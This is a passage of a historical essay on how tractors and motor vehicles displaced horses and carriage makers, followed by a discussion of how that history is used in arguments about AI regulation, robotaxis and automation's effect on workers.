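None of these explanations involves a law against tractors. Tractors worked mostly in private fields, where they did not frighten other people's horses or wear out public roads. The Horse Association of America argued against tractors, but the USDA took little part in the dispute. A *Small Farmer's Journal* review of *Mule South to Tractor South* describes the department's attitude to many of the resulting changes in southern society as "relatively disinterested". State governments paid more attention to horses, and after 1900 about half of them passed laws to register stallions offered for breeding.

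The clearest restriction on tractors came during the Second World War, when the federal government capped tractor production and rationed manufacturers' materials. White thinks that without these limits, production would have peaked much earlier than it did, in 1951. Even so, the number of tractors on farms rose from 1.9 million in 1942 to 2.4 million in 1945.

The New Deal made prices more stable and loans easier to get, which made it less risky for a farmer to spend a large sum on a machine. In *Regulation and the Revolution in United States Farm Productivity*, Clarke says this inadvertently sped up the switch from horses to tractors. If she is right about credit, the New Deal affected the switch more than any other policy.

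Crop controls may have had the opposite effect in parts of the South. Government allotments limited how much cotton or tobacco a farm could grow, and Csorba noted that a farmer with a small allotment usually could not afford a tractor and its implements without also doing paid work for others. Labour was also cheap there, so it is hard to say how many mules the allotments kept in use. By 1958 the southern states east of the Mississippi had 38 percent of the country's farm horses and mules, up from 17 percent in 1920. Nationally, about two thirds of the farms that still used work animals in 1956 did so on fewer than ten days in the year.

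## Carriage makers, horse dealers and their organisations

Most firms that built carriages and wagons had closed or changed trade by the mid-1920s, although American farmers still had 7.8 million horses and mules in 1950. Drivers and stable hands lost work more slowly than carriage makers. There was no other work for surplus horses, and their numbers fell mainly because breeders raised fewer colts.

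### The collapse of the carriage industry

The figures below come mostly from two Census Bureau reports, *The Carriage and Wagon Industry* and *Carriages and Wagons and Materials* (1922). The counts of carriage makers for 1914, 1925 and 1929 come from Thomas Kinney's history of the trade, as cited in Automobile and American Life's *Carriage Making* (2018).

| Year | All establishments, including parts makers | Makers of complete vehicles | Wage earners |
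|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 6,792 | Not known | 73,812 |
| 1904 | 5,588 | Not known | 77,882 |
| 1909 | 5,492 | 4,870 | 69,928 |
| 1914 | 5,057 | Over 4,600 | 52,391 |
| 1919 | 2,544 | 1,130 | 24,682 |
| 1925 | Not known | About 150 | Not known |
| 1929 | Not known | Under 90 | Not known |

The counts of establishments are not fully comparable. In 1909 the Bureau left out repair shops that made fewer than five vehicles a year, but its 1919 total included 1,156 shops that did only repairs. Three quarters of the 1919 establishments had fewer than six wage earners, so a later count that left out the smallest ones would be much lower. Some firms also dropped out of the count without closing. The Bureau explained that many carriage makers had turned to cars, and that it then counted these firms in the car industry.

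The number of wage earners fell by 65 percent between 1909 and 1919, although the country had about as many horses and mules in 1920 as in 1910. Families were buying cars instead of buggies, but farmers still needed horses in the fields. Makers also depended on sales of new vehicles, which fell before the number in use did.

Makers of fine carriages seem to have suffered first. Between 1904 and 1909, the carriage industry's workforce fell by 62 percent in Connecticut and 39 percent in Massachusetts, but rose by 14 percent in Illinois, where farmers needed wagons. Part of the fall in New England may be due to firms that had switched to making car bodies. The Carriage Builders' National Association met for the last time in 1926, according to the bookseller Woodslane's description of Kinney's book.

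### Cockshoot of Manchester

Joseph Cockshoot and Co. had built carriages for rich families in Lancashire and Cheshire since 1844. *Adapting to the emergence of the automobile* (Butt, 2017) uses the company's records to trace its move into cars. By 1902 its customers were buying cars as well as carriages. That December the directors told shareholders that a carriage lasted much longer if its owner also used a car. The firm could therefore lose orders even from customers who kept their carriages.

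The directors decided to open a motor department, but two of the six voted against it. One of them, Ezra Miller, was a harness maker, and cars did not need harness. Painters, carpenters and trimmers (who fitted upholstery) could do much the same work on a car body as on a carriage. Butt uses the membership of a coachbuilders' union to estimate that the change threatened about a third of the workforce.

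The department lost money in 1903, and profits from carriages covered the loss. Cockshoot knew how to build bodies but not how to repair engines or choose which cars to sell. It hired a mechanic from one of Manchester's first garages and bought a local dealer's business, which came with the right to sell two makes of car. Its first agencies did badly, but a later one for Renault did much better, and 78 of the 118 car bodies that Cockshoot built in 1907 were for Renaults. The firm had sold the last of its carriage stock by 1909.

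Cockshoot built 717 car bodies up to 1914, 242 in the 1920s and only 68 in the 1930s. Most customers now bought finished cars, and manufacturers were starting to press bodies from steel. Brian Norris, a member of the family that ran the firm, said that in the 1930s it kept the coachbuilding side going only "to keep the old men happy". By then Cockshoot earned its living mainly by selling cars. It had agreed to take 50 from the manufacturer Morris in 1919, and by 1925 Morris was supplying it with 2,200 a year.

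Coachbuilding skills therefore supported the firm for about twenty years, and its rich customers and reputation helped it to become a dealer. Other Manchester coachbuilders also survived, many by starting to make car bodies. Trade directories list about as many coachbuilders in 1931 as in 1901, but fewer wheelwrights.

### Studebaker and the firms that closed

Studebaker, of South Bend, Indiana, became the world's largest carriage maker in the nineteenth century, according to the Automotive Hall of Fame's *From horses to horsepower*. It began making car bodies in 1899 and brought out an electric car in 1902. From 1904 it sold petrol cars with bodies from South Bend and chassis from the Garford company in Ohio. Its carriages still outsold its cars in 1908.

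That year Studebaker agreed to sell the entire output of E-M-F, a Detroit car maker, and the two companies merged in 1911, according to American Auto History's *John Mohler Studebaker*. Studebaker gained a car factory and engineers without having to train its wagon makers to build engines. Autocar ranks Studebaker as the third largest American car maker in 1913. Bentley's *Studebaker Part 2* reports that the company sold 45,855 cars in 1915 through nearly 2,000 dealers.

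Until 1920 Studebaker made its cars in Detroit and its wagons and buggies in South Bend, according to the Los Angeles Times' *When Studebaker Ruled the Road*. It then gave up horse-drawn vehicles and began moving car production to South Bend. Some of the old crafts remained useful there. *History of the Studebaker Corporation* (Erskine, 1924) includes photographs of the South Bend works, where employees made springs, built wooden frames for closed cars and sewed upholstery. Albert Erskine, who was the company's president and so not a neutral judge, thought that no trade name in American industry had a better reputation. One of the dealers pictured in his book is the Shanghai Horse Bazaar & Motor Co., whose name suggests a horse dealer that had moved into cars.

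Adapting early did not always save a firm. The New Haven Carriage Company in Connecticut built its last carriage in 1907 and turned to making wood and metal car bodies, but went out of business in 1924, according to New Haven Biz's *The Golden Age of New Haven's Carriage Trade*. Cockshoot's body-building business also shrank in that decade, but Cockshoot and Studebaker lasted longer because they also sold complete cars.

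### Why plough makers succeeded with tractors

Farm implement makers were better placed than carriage makers, because a tractor replaced the horse but still needed a plough or harvester behind it. Olmstead and Rhode point out that, apart from Ford, the successful tractor makers came from the farm equipment industry. They think equipment firms could learn to make engines more easily than car firms could learn to serve farmers. The equipment firms already had dealers in farming areas, and farmers' suggestions helped them improve their machines.

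Dahlstrom's *After the Tractor Wars* names seven companies that made both tractors and most other farm machinery by the end of the 1920s. Six of them, including International Harvester and Deere, had grown mainly out of makers of ploughs, harvesters or threshing machines. The seventh, Allis-Chalmers, had made engines, turbines and mining equipment.

Experience with implements did not guarantee success, since the number of tractor makers fell from 186 in 1921 to 47 in 1929. Deere bought an engine company in 1918 to get into tractors and made no profit on them until 1926. The car maker Willys-Overland bought the Moline Plow Company in 1919 and tried to combine car and tractor production, but the plough company went through several bankruptcies. Even Ford, which once had three quarters of the market, stopped making tractors in the United States in 1928 to concentrate on a new car.

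### Drivers, stable hands and craftsmen

For a time, the number of jobs in Britain grew for both horse drivers and motor drivers. Butt's figures from the census of England and Wales show that people working in horse-drawn transport rose from 347,655 in 1901 to 374,587 in 1911. Motor drivers rose from 623 to 43,094 over the same decade, by which time they were about a tenth of the combined total. Haulage firms took on more horse drivers, while the number of cabmen, grooms and stablemen in public transport fell by a third, partly because of electric trams.

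The census recorded people's current occupations but not their previous ones, so it cannot show how many drivers moved from horses to motors. In private households, the number of coachmen and grooms fell by 8,127 between 1901 and 1911, while the number of chauffeurs reached 23,151. If every lost coachman and groom had become a chauffeur, they would have filled about a third of the chauffeurs' jobs. More could have switched if others replaced them in the stables, but many families clearly hired a chauffeur and kept their coachman.

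The balance between horse drivers and motor drivers changed quickly after 1911. By 1921 England and Wales had about as many motor drivers as horse drivers, although motor drivers were a majority in only one northern county.

The craftsmen are harder to trace. American carriage and wagon factories employed about 53,000 fewer wage earners in 1919 than in 1904. Some of these workers must have moved into car making, since whole firms did. The skills of harness makers and farriers were of little use on a car, though a blacksmith who shod horses could also do other metalwork.

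Far more people lost work on farms. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 tractors saved American farmers at least 3.44 billion hours of work a year, the equivalent of 1.72 million full-time workers. This was about 27 percent of the fall in farm employment since 1910, and 22 times the workforce of the carriage industry at its peak. By 1944, farmers were already saving 760 million hours a year on looking after horses and mules.

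Americans later found other uses for horses. A government survey in 1999 counted 5.3 million, including 3.2 million on farms, about as many as in 1960.

### The Horse Association of America

In October 1919 the US Department of Agriculture held a conference in Chicago on farm power. Supporters of horses and of tractors disagreed so strongly that they met separately on the first morning. The conference committee included Wayne Dinsmore, secretary of a society of Percheron draught horse breeders. Soon afterwards, breeders and related trades founded the Horse Association of America, with Dinsmore as secretary. The historian George Ellenberg, in a book chapter reprinted by Small Farmer's Journal, reports that the association raised more than $70,000 in its first eight months. Its supporters included breed societies, vets, farriers and grain marketers.

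Dinsmore told the first annual meeting that horsemen had been living in a "fool's paradise" while motor manufacturers advertised without opposition. The association set out to counter that advertising. One leaflet cited an Oklahoma ranch where tractors had cost three times as much as mules. One ranch is weak evidence, but the general argument about cost was reasonable at the time. A study of 286 farms in Ohio, Indiana and Illinois found that tractors were cheaper than horses in 1920, when feed was expensive, but horses were cheaper the next year.

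The association also argued that tractors made farmers dependent on others. A farmer could raise his own colts and grow their feed, but he had to buy fuel and spare parts. According to Olmstead and Rhode, the association blamed this dependence for many farm bankruptcies of the early 1920s. Tractors cannot have ruined many farmers in this way, because fewer than 4 percent of farms had one in 1920.

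Dinsmore's argument about crop prices was stronger. In the newspaper report *Motor Age Cause of Farmers Loss* (Utah Digital Newspapers), he blamed motor vehicles for low crop prices, because land that had grown horse feed now grew food. Olmstead and Rhode's work supports him. But one farmer's decision had no noticeable effect on prices, so even a farmer who accepted the whole argument would have done better to buy a tractor if it saved him money.

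A tax or a limit on tractors could have changed that calculation. During the Depression an Ohio farmer suggested that the government impose a punitive tax on tractors, and some observers wanted a subsidy for the draught-animal trade. Dinsmore accepted that the Department of Agriculture could not compel farmers to use horses, but asked it to publicise the benefits of horses. The department refused to favour either side and left the choice to farmers.

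Dinsmore sometimes reported the department's views carelessly. In November 1921 H. C. Taylor, a senior department official, told the association's meeting about research on the costs of horses and tractors. A week later Dinsmore reported in a press bulletin that national authorities had "unreservedly endorsed the horse" for farm work and city haulage. The tractor manufacturers complained to the Secretary of Agriculture. Taylor said the bulletin was Dinsmore's own interpretation, but the department did not publicly correct it.

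The association's largest practical campaign was for the "big hitch", a team of eight to twelve horses that could pull heavier implements than a small team. This let one man do the work of two or three. In 1927 and 1928 the campaign included 380 demonstrations in Iowa, 142 in Wisconsin and 109 in South Dakota, often with help from the states' agricultural advisers. An official yearbook praised the method, and some South Dakota farmers adopted it. But the association judged horses by how much land one man could work in a day, and tractors were soon much better by that measure.

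### Horses in the cities

City governments in the 1920s were restricting horses rather than motor vehicles. Los Angeles banned horse-drawn vehicles from its centre at rush hour in 1924, according to PBS SoCal's *When L.A. Was a Horse-Powered Town*. Two years later, a Chicago business association urged the council to keep horse-drawn vehicles off some central streets, according to *Slower Traffic*, a newspaper report on Papers Past.

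In December 1925 Washington barred horse-drawn vehicles and vehicles with solid tyres from certain streets to relieve congestion. Ghosts of DC's *When Washington Tried to Ban Horses From Its Streets* (2026) reports that associations of merchants and commercial vehicle owners said they would go to court. Many small coal, dairy and produce businesses still used horses and could not afford trucks. But in 1927 an appeals court ruled in *District of Columbia v. Wheeler* that the city's director of traffic could exclude horses from main roads. The challenge therefore gained horse owners at most about two years on a limited number of streets.

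### How much delay the horse interests obtained

The Horse Association's campaign had no visible effect on the tractor figures. The number of tractors on American farms grew by about 14 percent a year in the 1920s, to 920,000 in 1930. If the 1930 number would have been 5 percent higher without the association, the campaign delayed growth by a little over four months, an effect too small to detect. To cause a delay of even one year, the association would have had to keep about 130,000 tractors off farms.

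The use of horses recovered somewhat during the Depression. According to Time, Dinsmore toured Illinois and Iowa and told reporters he had found 18 horses at work in the fields for every tractor. But farmers were short of cash and horse feed was cheap, which is enough to explain the recovery without the association's efforts.

In Britain, coach and carriage interests did even less to organise against the car after 1890. Many coachbuilders thought cars noisy, smelly and unreliable. In 1897 Simpson and Bodman, a Manchester firm whose partners included a carriage builder, wrote that no village wheelwright would risk his reputation by recommending a French car as a private carriage. But the firm was itself making commercial motor vehicles. Butt mentions hostility to motorists from people in the horse trade, but the disputes he documents took place inside firms like Cockshoot. The carriage trade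 did not stop Parliament from freeing light vehicles from the earlier restrictions in 1896, and the records of 1865 do not support the claim that it had lobbied for that year's Act.

A coachbuilder who refused to work on cars could hold back his own firm, but his customers could still buy cars elsewhere. The Manchester coachbuilder Anne Cowburn opened a motor department only in 1909, six years after Cockshoot, and by then local motorists could buy from several other firms. The companies with the most money to spend on resisting motor vehicles often had more to gain from selling or using them. Studebaker sold cars, International Harvester sold tractors, and the large tram and bus companies replaced their own horses. Vets, farriers and horse breeders had fewer ways to profit from the change, but they could only try to persuade farmers not to buy tractors.

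## How the episode is used in arguments about AI

Some opponents of regulation compare rules for artificial intelligence (AI) to the Red Flag Act and expect them to hold back a useful technology. Some people who worry about AI's effect on jobs compare human workers to the horses that motor vehicles replaced.

### The Red Flag Act as a warning

A September 2025 Human Progress column on driverless cars responded to Louise Haigh, a Labour politician who had warned that automated vehicles could repeat "the ravages of deindustrialisation". The column argued that politicians usually resist new technology through "safety" rules, and cited the 1865 Act as an early case of politicians sacrificing innovation to protect incumbents.

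A post from the American Enterprise Institute, a research organisation that favours free markets, quotes the Act's flag clause as an early response to a new general-purpose technology. Its picture shows a man carrying a red flag in front of an early car, although Parliament abolished the flag requirement in England seven years before Benz built his first car. The legal writer Lindsey (2026) lists the Red Flag Acts under "Regulation That Caused Unintended Harm", separately from American laws on steamboats, medicines and meat.

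In South Korea the Act is a familiar political reference. President Moon Jae-in cited it in August 2018 when he called for looser ownership rules for internet-only banks. A 2023 column in Asia Business Daily describes the Act as a law to protect British coachmen, carriage operators and carriage makers.

The full argument runs as follows:

1. Businesses that depended on horses and railways got Parliament to restrict a rival.
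2. They used safety as an excuse.
3. The restrictions made the new machines far less useful.
4. Britain lost its chance to lead in motor cars as a result.
5. Rules on AI have similar backers today and would have similar effects.

### Incumbents and safety

The records of 1865 show that engine owners, not railways or coach owners, promoted the bill, but peers who wanted tighter control of engines probably added the flag requirement. The steam-carriage tolls of 1831 are a better example of obstruction, though the carriages also had serious mechanical faults.

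Incumbents lobby openly in today's disputes over driverless vehicles. The Teamsters, an American union named after the drivers of horse-drawn wagons, support a Massachusetts bill that would require a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. Revere Journal's *Mass. Teamsters push bill to require human control in driverless cars* (2025) reports that the bill addresses both public safety and jobs. The California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2025) describes a California bill that would ban vehicles without a human operator from delivering goods to homes and businesses.

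Critics are right that the Massachusetts rule has backers with jobs to protect, but this does not make the safety concern false. In San Francisco, driverless cars caused trouble around the July celebrations and stopped during power cuts in December. KQED reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new standards, including proof that the vehicles could cope with large crowds. In 1865, the Home Secretary also had reports of fatal accidents, although some of the fear of engines was exaggerated.

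A rule can address a danger without requiring an attendant. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law that fines companies whose robotaxis (driverless taxis) block emergency crews for 30 minutes or more, according to *"사이렌 울려도 먹통"…美 캘리포니아, 응급차 가로막은 'AI 로보택시'에 철퇴* (유, 2026). The law penalizes a specific harm and lets companies decide how to prevent it. The 1865 Act instead specified how many people owners had to employ and where one of them had to walk.

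### What an operator rule would cost

Having to employ a third attendant did not make the traction engine uneconomic. If haulage by engine was anywhere near as cheap as the Earl of Caithness claimed, the saving could easily cover another man's wages. The speed limit of 4 miles an hour did more damage because it took away the main advantage of light, fast vehicles.

The main advantage of a robotaxi is that the company does not pay a driver. If drivers, operators and remote assistants all cost $20 an hour, an operator in every car would remove the whole saving, while one remote assistant looking after ten cars would cost $2 an hour per car. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes a bill that would regulate this ratio and require assistants to be in the United States and hold a California driving licence. Under such a law, the cost would depend far more on the permitted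 ratio than on whether there was a staffing rule.

The comparison with the 1865 Act works for a rule that requires an operator in every driverless car, as long as the comparison is to the effect of the Act's speed limit on light vehicles. It works much less well for rules that require emergency plans or accident reports, because these rules preserve most of the saving from removing the driver.

### The delay and the law's wording

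The old law probably delayed British motoring by only two or three years, partly because drivers could import French and German cars as soon as it changed. A country that restricts AI while others develop it could likewise catch up by importing the technology. If all the leading countries adopted the same restriction, none of them could import from a more advanced country, and the British delay would be a poor guide to how long theirs would last.

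The Red Flag comparison is most useful as a warning that laws can end up applying to technologies they weren't written for. Parliament meant the 1865 rules for heavy steam engines, but they later covered petrol cars too.

*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* identifies a related problem in an AI bill that defined the most advanced models by both the amount of computing used to train them and its cost. Because computing gets cheaper, a developer could soon build a very large model and stay below the bill's cost threshold. On one projection, training that cost about $155 million in 2024 would cost $31 million by 2029. By early 2025, Anthropic had trained its Claude 3.7 model with just under 10^26 operations for a few tens of millions of dollars.

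The British definition was too broad, while a fixed cost threshold would exclude models that the drafters meant to cover. An expiry date may not fix either problem, since Parliament kept renewing the temporary Act of 1865.

### Taxis and AI law in South Korea

The South Korean dispute over robotaxis is closer to the history of London's buses than to the Act of 1865. In December 2026 the federation of taxi companies asked the government to bring robotaxis in under existing taxi licences and keep the cap on their number, with extra permits for firms that met technical conditions. *택시업계 "자율주행 택시도 기존 면허 기반으로" 공론화* (정, 2026) reports this request and a survey of 75 taxi companies and 312 drivers. The survey found that 77 percent of the companies favoured robotaxis, mainly because they expected relief from wage costs and a shortage of drivers, while 54 percent of the drivers were opposed and 72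 percent saw a serious threat to jobs.

The companies want both the new machines and control over who may run them. Thomas Tilling's managers in London similarly hoped that converting the old companies' fleets would keep new companies out. An official at the transport ministry warned that relying on existing licences could make it hard for new operators to enter. About 160,000 of the country's 250,000 taxis belong to individual owners, who did not take part in the December discussion and might disagree.

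In ITIF's *Korea Needs to Fix Mobility Market Before Robotaxis Arrive* (2026), Robert Atkinson and Sejin Kim argue for reform. They object to minimum fleet sizes and to officials deciding case by case who may enter the market, and think these rules may hold robotaxis back more than the technology does. The government has been moving towards looser rules. In October 2026 it planned to relax the requirement for a driver and put more than 3,000 autonomous vehicles into test cities from 2027, according to 박's *무인 로보택시 상용화 속도…내년 실증차 3000대 투입* (2026).

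Korea's general AI law has a different origin. *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) attributes the law's early resemblance to European law partly to the incentives of the agency that led the work. The story of coachmen and railways leaves out the possibility that a regulator can want a broad law for its own reasons. In February 2025 the head of the Korean internet companies' association asked for AI regulations to be applied gradually, and *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* (Asia Business Daily) reports a request for two to three years' grace. The law took effect on 22 January 2026 with one year's grace (Chung, 2026, *Korea Introduces AI Basic Act to Promote Innovation and Trustworthy AI Governance*).

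### The case for early rules

People who favour early safety rules usually say there is no need to choose between safety and progress. Lord Holmes, who introduced an AI bill in the British Parliament, called the choice "complete nonsense" (Hogg, 2025, *‘Complete nonsense’ to choose between AI innovation and regulation*). Branch (2025), in testimony to Congress for the consumer group Public Citizen, argued that a lack of early guardrails "does not accelerate progress" but multiplies harm, destabilises markets and erodes trust. In Korea, Jeon Chang-bae, who heads an AI ethics association, said in an interview that the country regulates AI less than the United States or China and needs a central body for safety (박, 2026, *한국, 미국·중국보다 AI 규제 안해…안전 고민하는 컨트롤타워 세워야*).

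Some of the history supports them. The number of road steamers in Britain grew faster after the 1861 Act gave them legal recognition and fair tolls. London's police probably made motor buses lighter and safer while delaying some models by a few months. But Branch's claim about progress is too general. The number of American motor vehicles grew very fast in the early 1900s, when few states had special rules for them. Sales figures do not measure accidents or public trust, so they do not settle the rest of Branch's argument.

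The James Madison Institute's *America's Forgotten Secret to Innovation* (2026) recommends the opposite policy, in which governments let a technology spread, deal with harms step by step once they are proven, and then extend the policies that work. This policy might not have prevented the Red Flag Act, because traction engines were already on the roads in the 1850s and Parliament wrote the 1865 rules after several years of complaints and some deaths. The institute also cites the steamboat as an example of Americans' willingness to try things first, but Lindsey's account of steamboats has a section called "What Happens When You Overlook Oversight".

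A national law can also free a technology from local rules. The Washington Examiner's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI* regrets that Congress failed to pass two bills on driverless cars in 2017, either of which would have overridden some state regulations. The British Act of 1861 did something similar by replacing hostile local tolls. It is a better precedent for such bills than the Red Flag Act, but it also shows a risk, because local opponents could use its banning orders to keep engines off the roads.

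### Leontief and Jones on workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1966, and again in 1982 in the Scientific American article *The Distribution of Work and Income*. He expected machines to reduce the need for human labour much as tractors had reduced the need for horses. American unemployment had been rising from one business cycle to the next, and it passed 10 percent in 1982. It then fell and has mostly stayed below that level since, and typical real wages have not had the lasting fall that Leontief feared.

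Leontief's forecast has been wrong for four decades, but a prediction in 1839 that steam would make horses obsolete would have been wrong for about seventy years before it came true. A failed forecast is evidence that machines were still creating more work than they removed, but it doesn't prove that they always will.

Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, revived the comparison in *Horses*, a December 2025 essay. Jones argues that engines improved steadily for two centuries but became equivalent to horses suddenly. Jones also cites chess programs, which improved steadily and passed the best humans within a few years, and Anthropic's own AI, which within about six months took over most of the questions Jones used to answer for new colleagues.

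Chess ratings show how steady improvement can produce a sudden change. A player rated d points above an opponent can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

of the available points. This is a logistic curve. A player expects 10 percent when rated 382 points below the opponent and 90 percent when rated 382 points above. A program that gains 50 points a year, the pace Jones gives, needs about 15 years to cover the distance between them. For decades before that it loses almost every game, however much it improves.

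Steam engines did become more efficient at a fairly steady rate. According to DeLong's *The Vibe-Horsing Coal-&-Steam Revolution of the 1700s*, they turned about 0.5 percent of the heat in their fuel into work around 1750, 2 percent in 1800, 10 percent in 1850 and 20 percent in 1900, an average gain of 28 percent a decade. But a road vehicle needed a light engine more than an efficient one, and much of the progress in making engines lighter came in about ten years, between Daimler's first light engines and De Dion's of 1895.

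### Checking the 90 percent claim

Jones writes that 90 percent of American horses disappeared between 1930 and 1950, but the essay's chart shows horses per person, which falls faster than the number of horses when the population is growing. The table combines the counts of farm horses and mules given earlier with census population figures.

| Year | Horses and mules on farms | Population | Animals per 1,000 people |
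|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 24.2 million | 92 million | 263 |
| 1920 | 25.7 million | 106 million | 242 |
| 1930 | 19.1 million | 123 million | 155 |
| 1940 | 14.5 million | 132 million | 110 |
| 1950 | 7.8 million | 151 million | 52 |
| 1960 | About 3 million | 179 million | 17 |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number of animals fell by 59 percent, and the number per person fell by about two thirds. Including town horses barely changes these figures, since only about 300,000 were left in 1930. The 1950 total was about 70 percent below the 1918 peak. Even the number per person was not 90 percent below its 1910 level until about 1954, when farms had 4.1 million animals.

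The decline was nearly complete, but on American farms it took about four decades, not the two that Jones gives. This matters because Jones hopes that people will get as long as horses had, and doubts that they will get even two decades.

Horses were replaced more suddenly in some kinds of work than in others. Trains displaced the Liverpool and Manchester coaches in under three years, and electric trams replaced horse trams in about ten. Tractors took about 32 years to replace horses on farms, where a horse did many jobs. If AI follows this pattern, workers with one narrow task could lose it very quickly, while people whose jobs combine many tasks would have more time.

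### Why comparative advantage did not save the horse

Economists often answer Leontief with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if one producer is better at everything, total output is higher when each does the work it is relatively best at. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues used this principle in 2015 to argue that most workers would still have useful tasks in a much more automated economy.

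Horses had a comparative advantage too. Suppose that in a day a horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton carried one mile), and a tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs, but it gives up 10 ton-miles of haulage for each acre it ploughs, while the horse gives up only 5, so the horse should plough. A farmer who has 3 acres to plough each day and can sell any spare haulage has the following choice.

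| | Keep the horse | Sell the horse |
|---|---|---|
| Ploughed by the horse | 1 acre | None |
| Ploughed by the tractor | 2 acres | 3 acres |
| Share of the tractor's day left for haulage | 60% | 40% |
| Haulage sold | 30 ton-miles | 20 ton-miles |

The horse adds 10 ton-miles of haulage a day. If haulage sells for 5 cents a ton-mile, the horse brings in 50 cents, and a farmer who spends 40 cents a day on its upkeep should keep it. If cheap motor transport lowers the price to 3 cents, the horse brings in only 30 cents and the farmer should sell it, even though its comparative advantage in ploughing is unchanged. The farmer can use comparative advantage to decide which job to give the horse, but not to work out whether that job will cover its upkeep.

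The cost of tractors also limits what a horse can earn. If farmers can hire as many tractors as they like at $1.50 a day, ploughing an acre by tractor costs 30 cents. Nobody would then pay more than 30 cents for a horse to plough it, whatever the price of haulage.

The fall in feed prices lowered the amount a horse had to earn, but it did not reduce the cost of the time a farmer spent looking after it. That time became more valuable as farm wages rose in the 1940s.

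For a person, the equivalent of a horse's upkeep is the income needed to live. AI might make many goods cheaper, but if housing stayed expensive, a worker's wage could still fall below that amount. Comparative advantage alone does not rule this out.

### Tabarrok's reply

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, accepts that comparative advantage is not enough and gives three other reasons why people should do better than horses. The reply is partly to a model by Matthew Barnett that treats AI systems as additional workers. In a standard version of such a model, total output is K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital (such as buildings and machines), L is labour, and α is capital's share of income. The wage is then

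(1 − α) × (K/L)^α

If α is one third and AI suddenly makes the labour supply ten times as large, the wage falls by 54 percent. It recovers if capital also grows tenfold, but that could take a long time.

Tabarrok objects that this model makes AI a perfect substitute for people. Perfect substitutes exchange at the same rate in every task, so an AI that did the work of ten software engineers would also have to do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. Even workers with and without a college degree are far from perfect substitutes. If AI's advantage varies between tasks, each person can free AI systems for the work those systems do best, and so produces more as AI spreads. Tabarrok says that horses did not benefit in this way because engines were better than horses by about the same margin in every task horses did.

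The farm evidence contradicts this account of horses. Early tractors could do far more of the work on a wheat farm than on a corn farm. Horses kept their place in farming mainly while there was work tractors could not do, and engineers closed those gaps one at a time. A machine also does not have to be a perfect substitute to displace its rival. In the example above, the tractor is five times as good as the horse at ploughing and ten times as good at hauling. The farmer may still sell the horse because, as Tabarrok concedes, prices can fall by more than productivity rises.

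The argument about technology and capital is better. Tabarrok points out that farmers still earn a living even though food has become much cheaper, because machines let each farmer produce far more. He contrasts them with horses, which cannot drive tractors. Horses gained from some inventions. A horse towing a canal boat could move about fifty times as much as one pulling a cart, and railways gave horses more work at stations. But horses could not learn a different job when that work ended.

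Tabarrok's third reason is that people own the AI systems and will spend much of the extra income on things other people make or do. Money tends to go to services that machines have not made cheap, such as health care and restaurant meals. Laws that keep AI out of certain industries may also support wages, and the Massachusetts operator bill would be one of them.

Tabarrok describes ways the argument could fail. AI might stop becoming more intelligent while robots improve greatly, which would make machines closer to perfect substitutes for human workers without adding much to other progress. People might also spend most of their income on goods that only AI could supply, such as status symbols in a virtual world.

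### Learning, property and votes

In a March 2026 Atlantic article that DeLong quotes, Annie Lowrey tells workers to ask whether they are coal or a horse. Better steam engines used less coal for each job, but this made steam power so much cheaper that total demand for coal rose. DeLong expects demand for occupations that can use AI as a tool, such as software engineering, to rise at first as it did for coal, but thinks any set of tasks could eventually be replaced as horses were. Demand for horses also rose with the railways, before motor vehicles replaced them.

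People can change occupation, and some early motor drivers had probably worked with horses. But driverless lorries do not offer the driving jobs that early lorries did. Tabarrok's case depends on people continuing to find work that AI cannot do more cheaply, including in new jobs that AI creates.

A larger difference between horses and people is that people can own property. Horses received none of the savings from tractors, while a person who owns shares or land can gain from automation even if wages fall. Tabarrok says that humans own the AI systems, which is true of humans as a group, but this ownership does not help a taxi driver who has no share in it. DeLong therefore thinks distribution and institutions are more likely obstacles than technology. He contrasts the broad middle-class prosperity that Kodak brought to Rochester, New York, with an economy of a few billionaires and many people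 in insecure work.

Falling demand also affects people differently than horses. Horse numbers fell mainly because breeders raised fewer colts, so a drop in numbers did not mean that as many living horses had lost their work. People whose work is no longer in demand still need an income. The better comparison with horse numbers is therefore employment and pay. Breeding fell well before most working horses left the farms, and employers might similarly cut hiring before they dismiss experienced staff.

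Workers can also vote and organise. The Horse Association of America could not get the government to favour horses over tractors, but farmers obtained price supports and loans during the Depression, and some used this help to buy tractors. Taxi drivers today can press for a rule that keeps a person in every car, or for support while their work changes. The Bank of Korea prefers support. Its September 2025 report, described in Asia Business Daily's *US and China Take the Lead with Massive Investments*, recommends easier entry for autonomous taxis and reforms to soften the effect on existing taxi workers.
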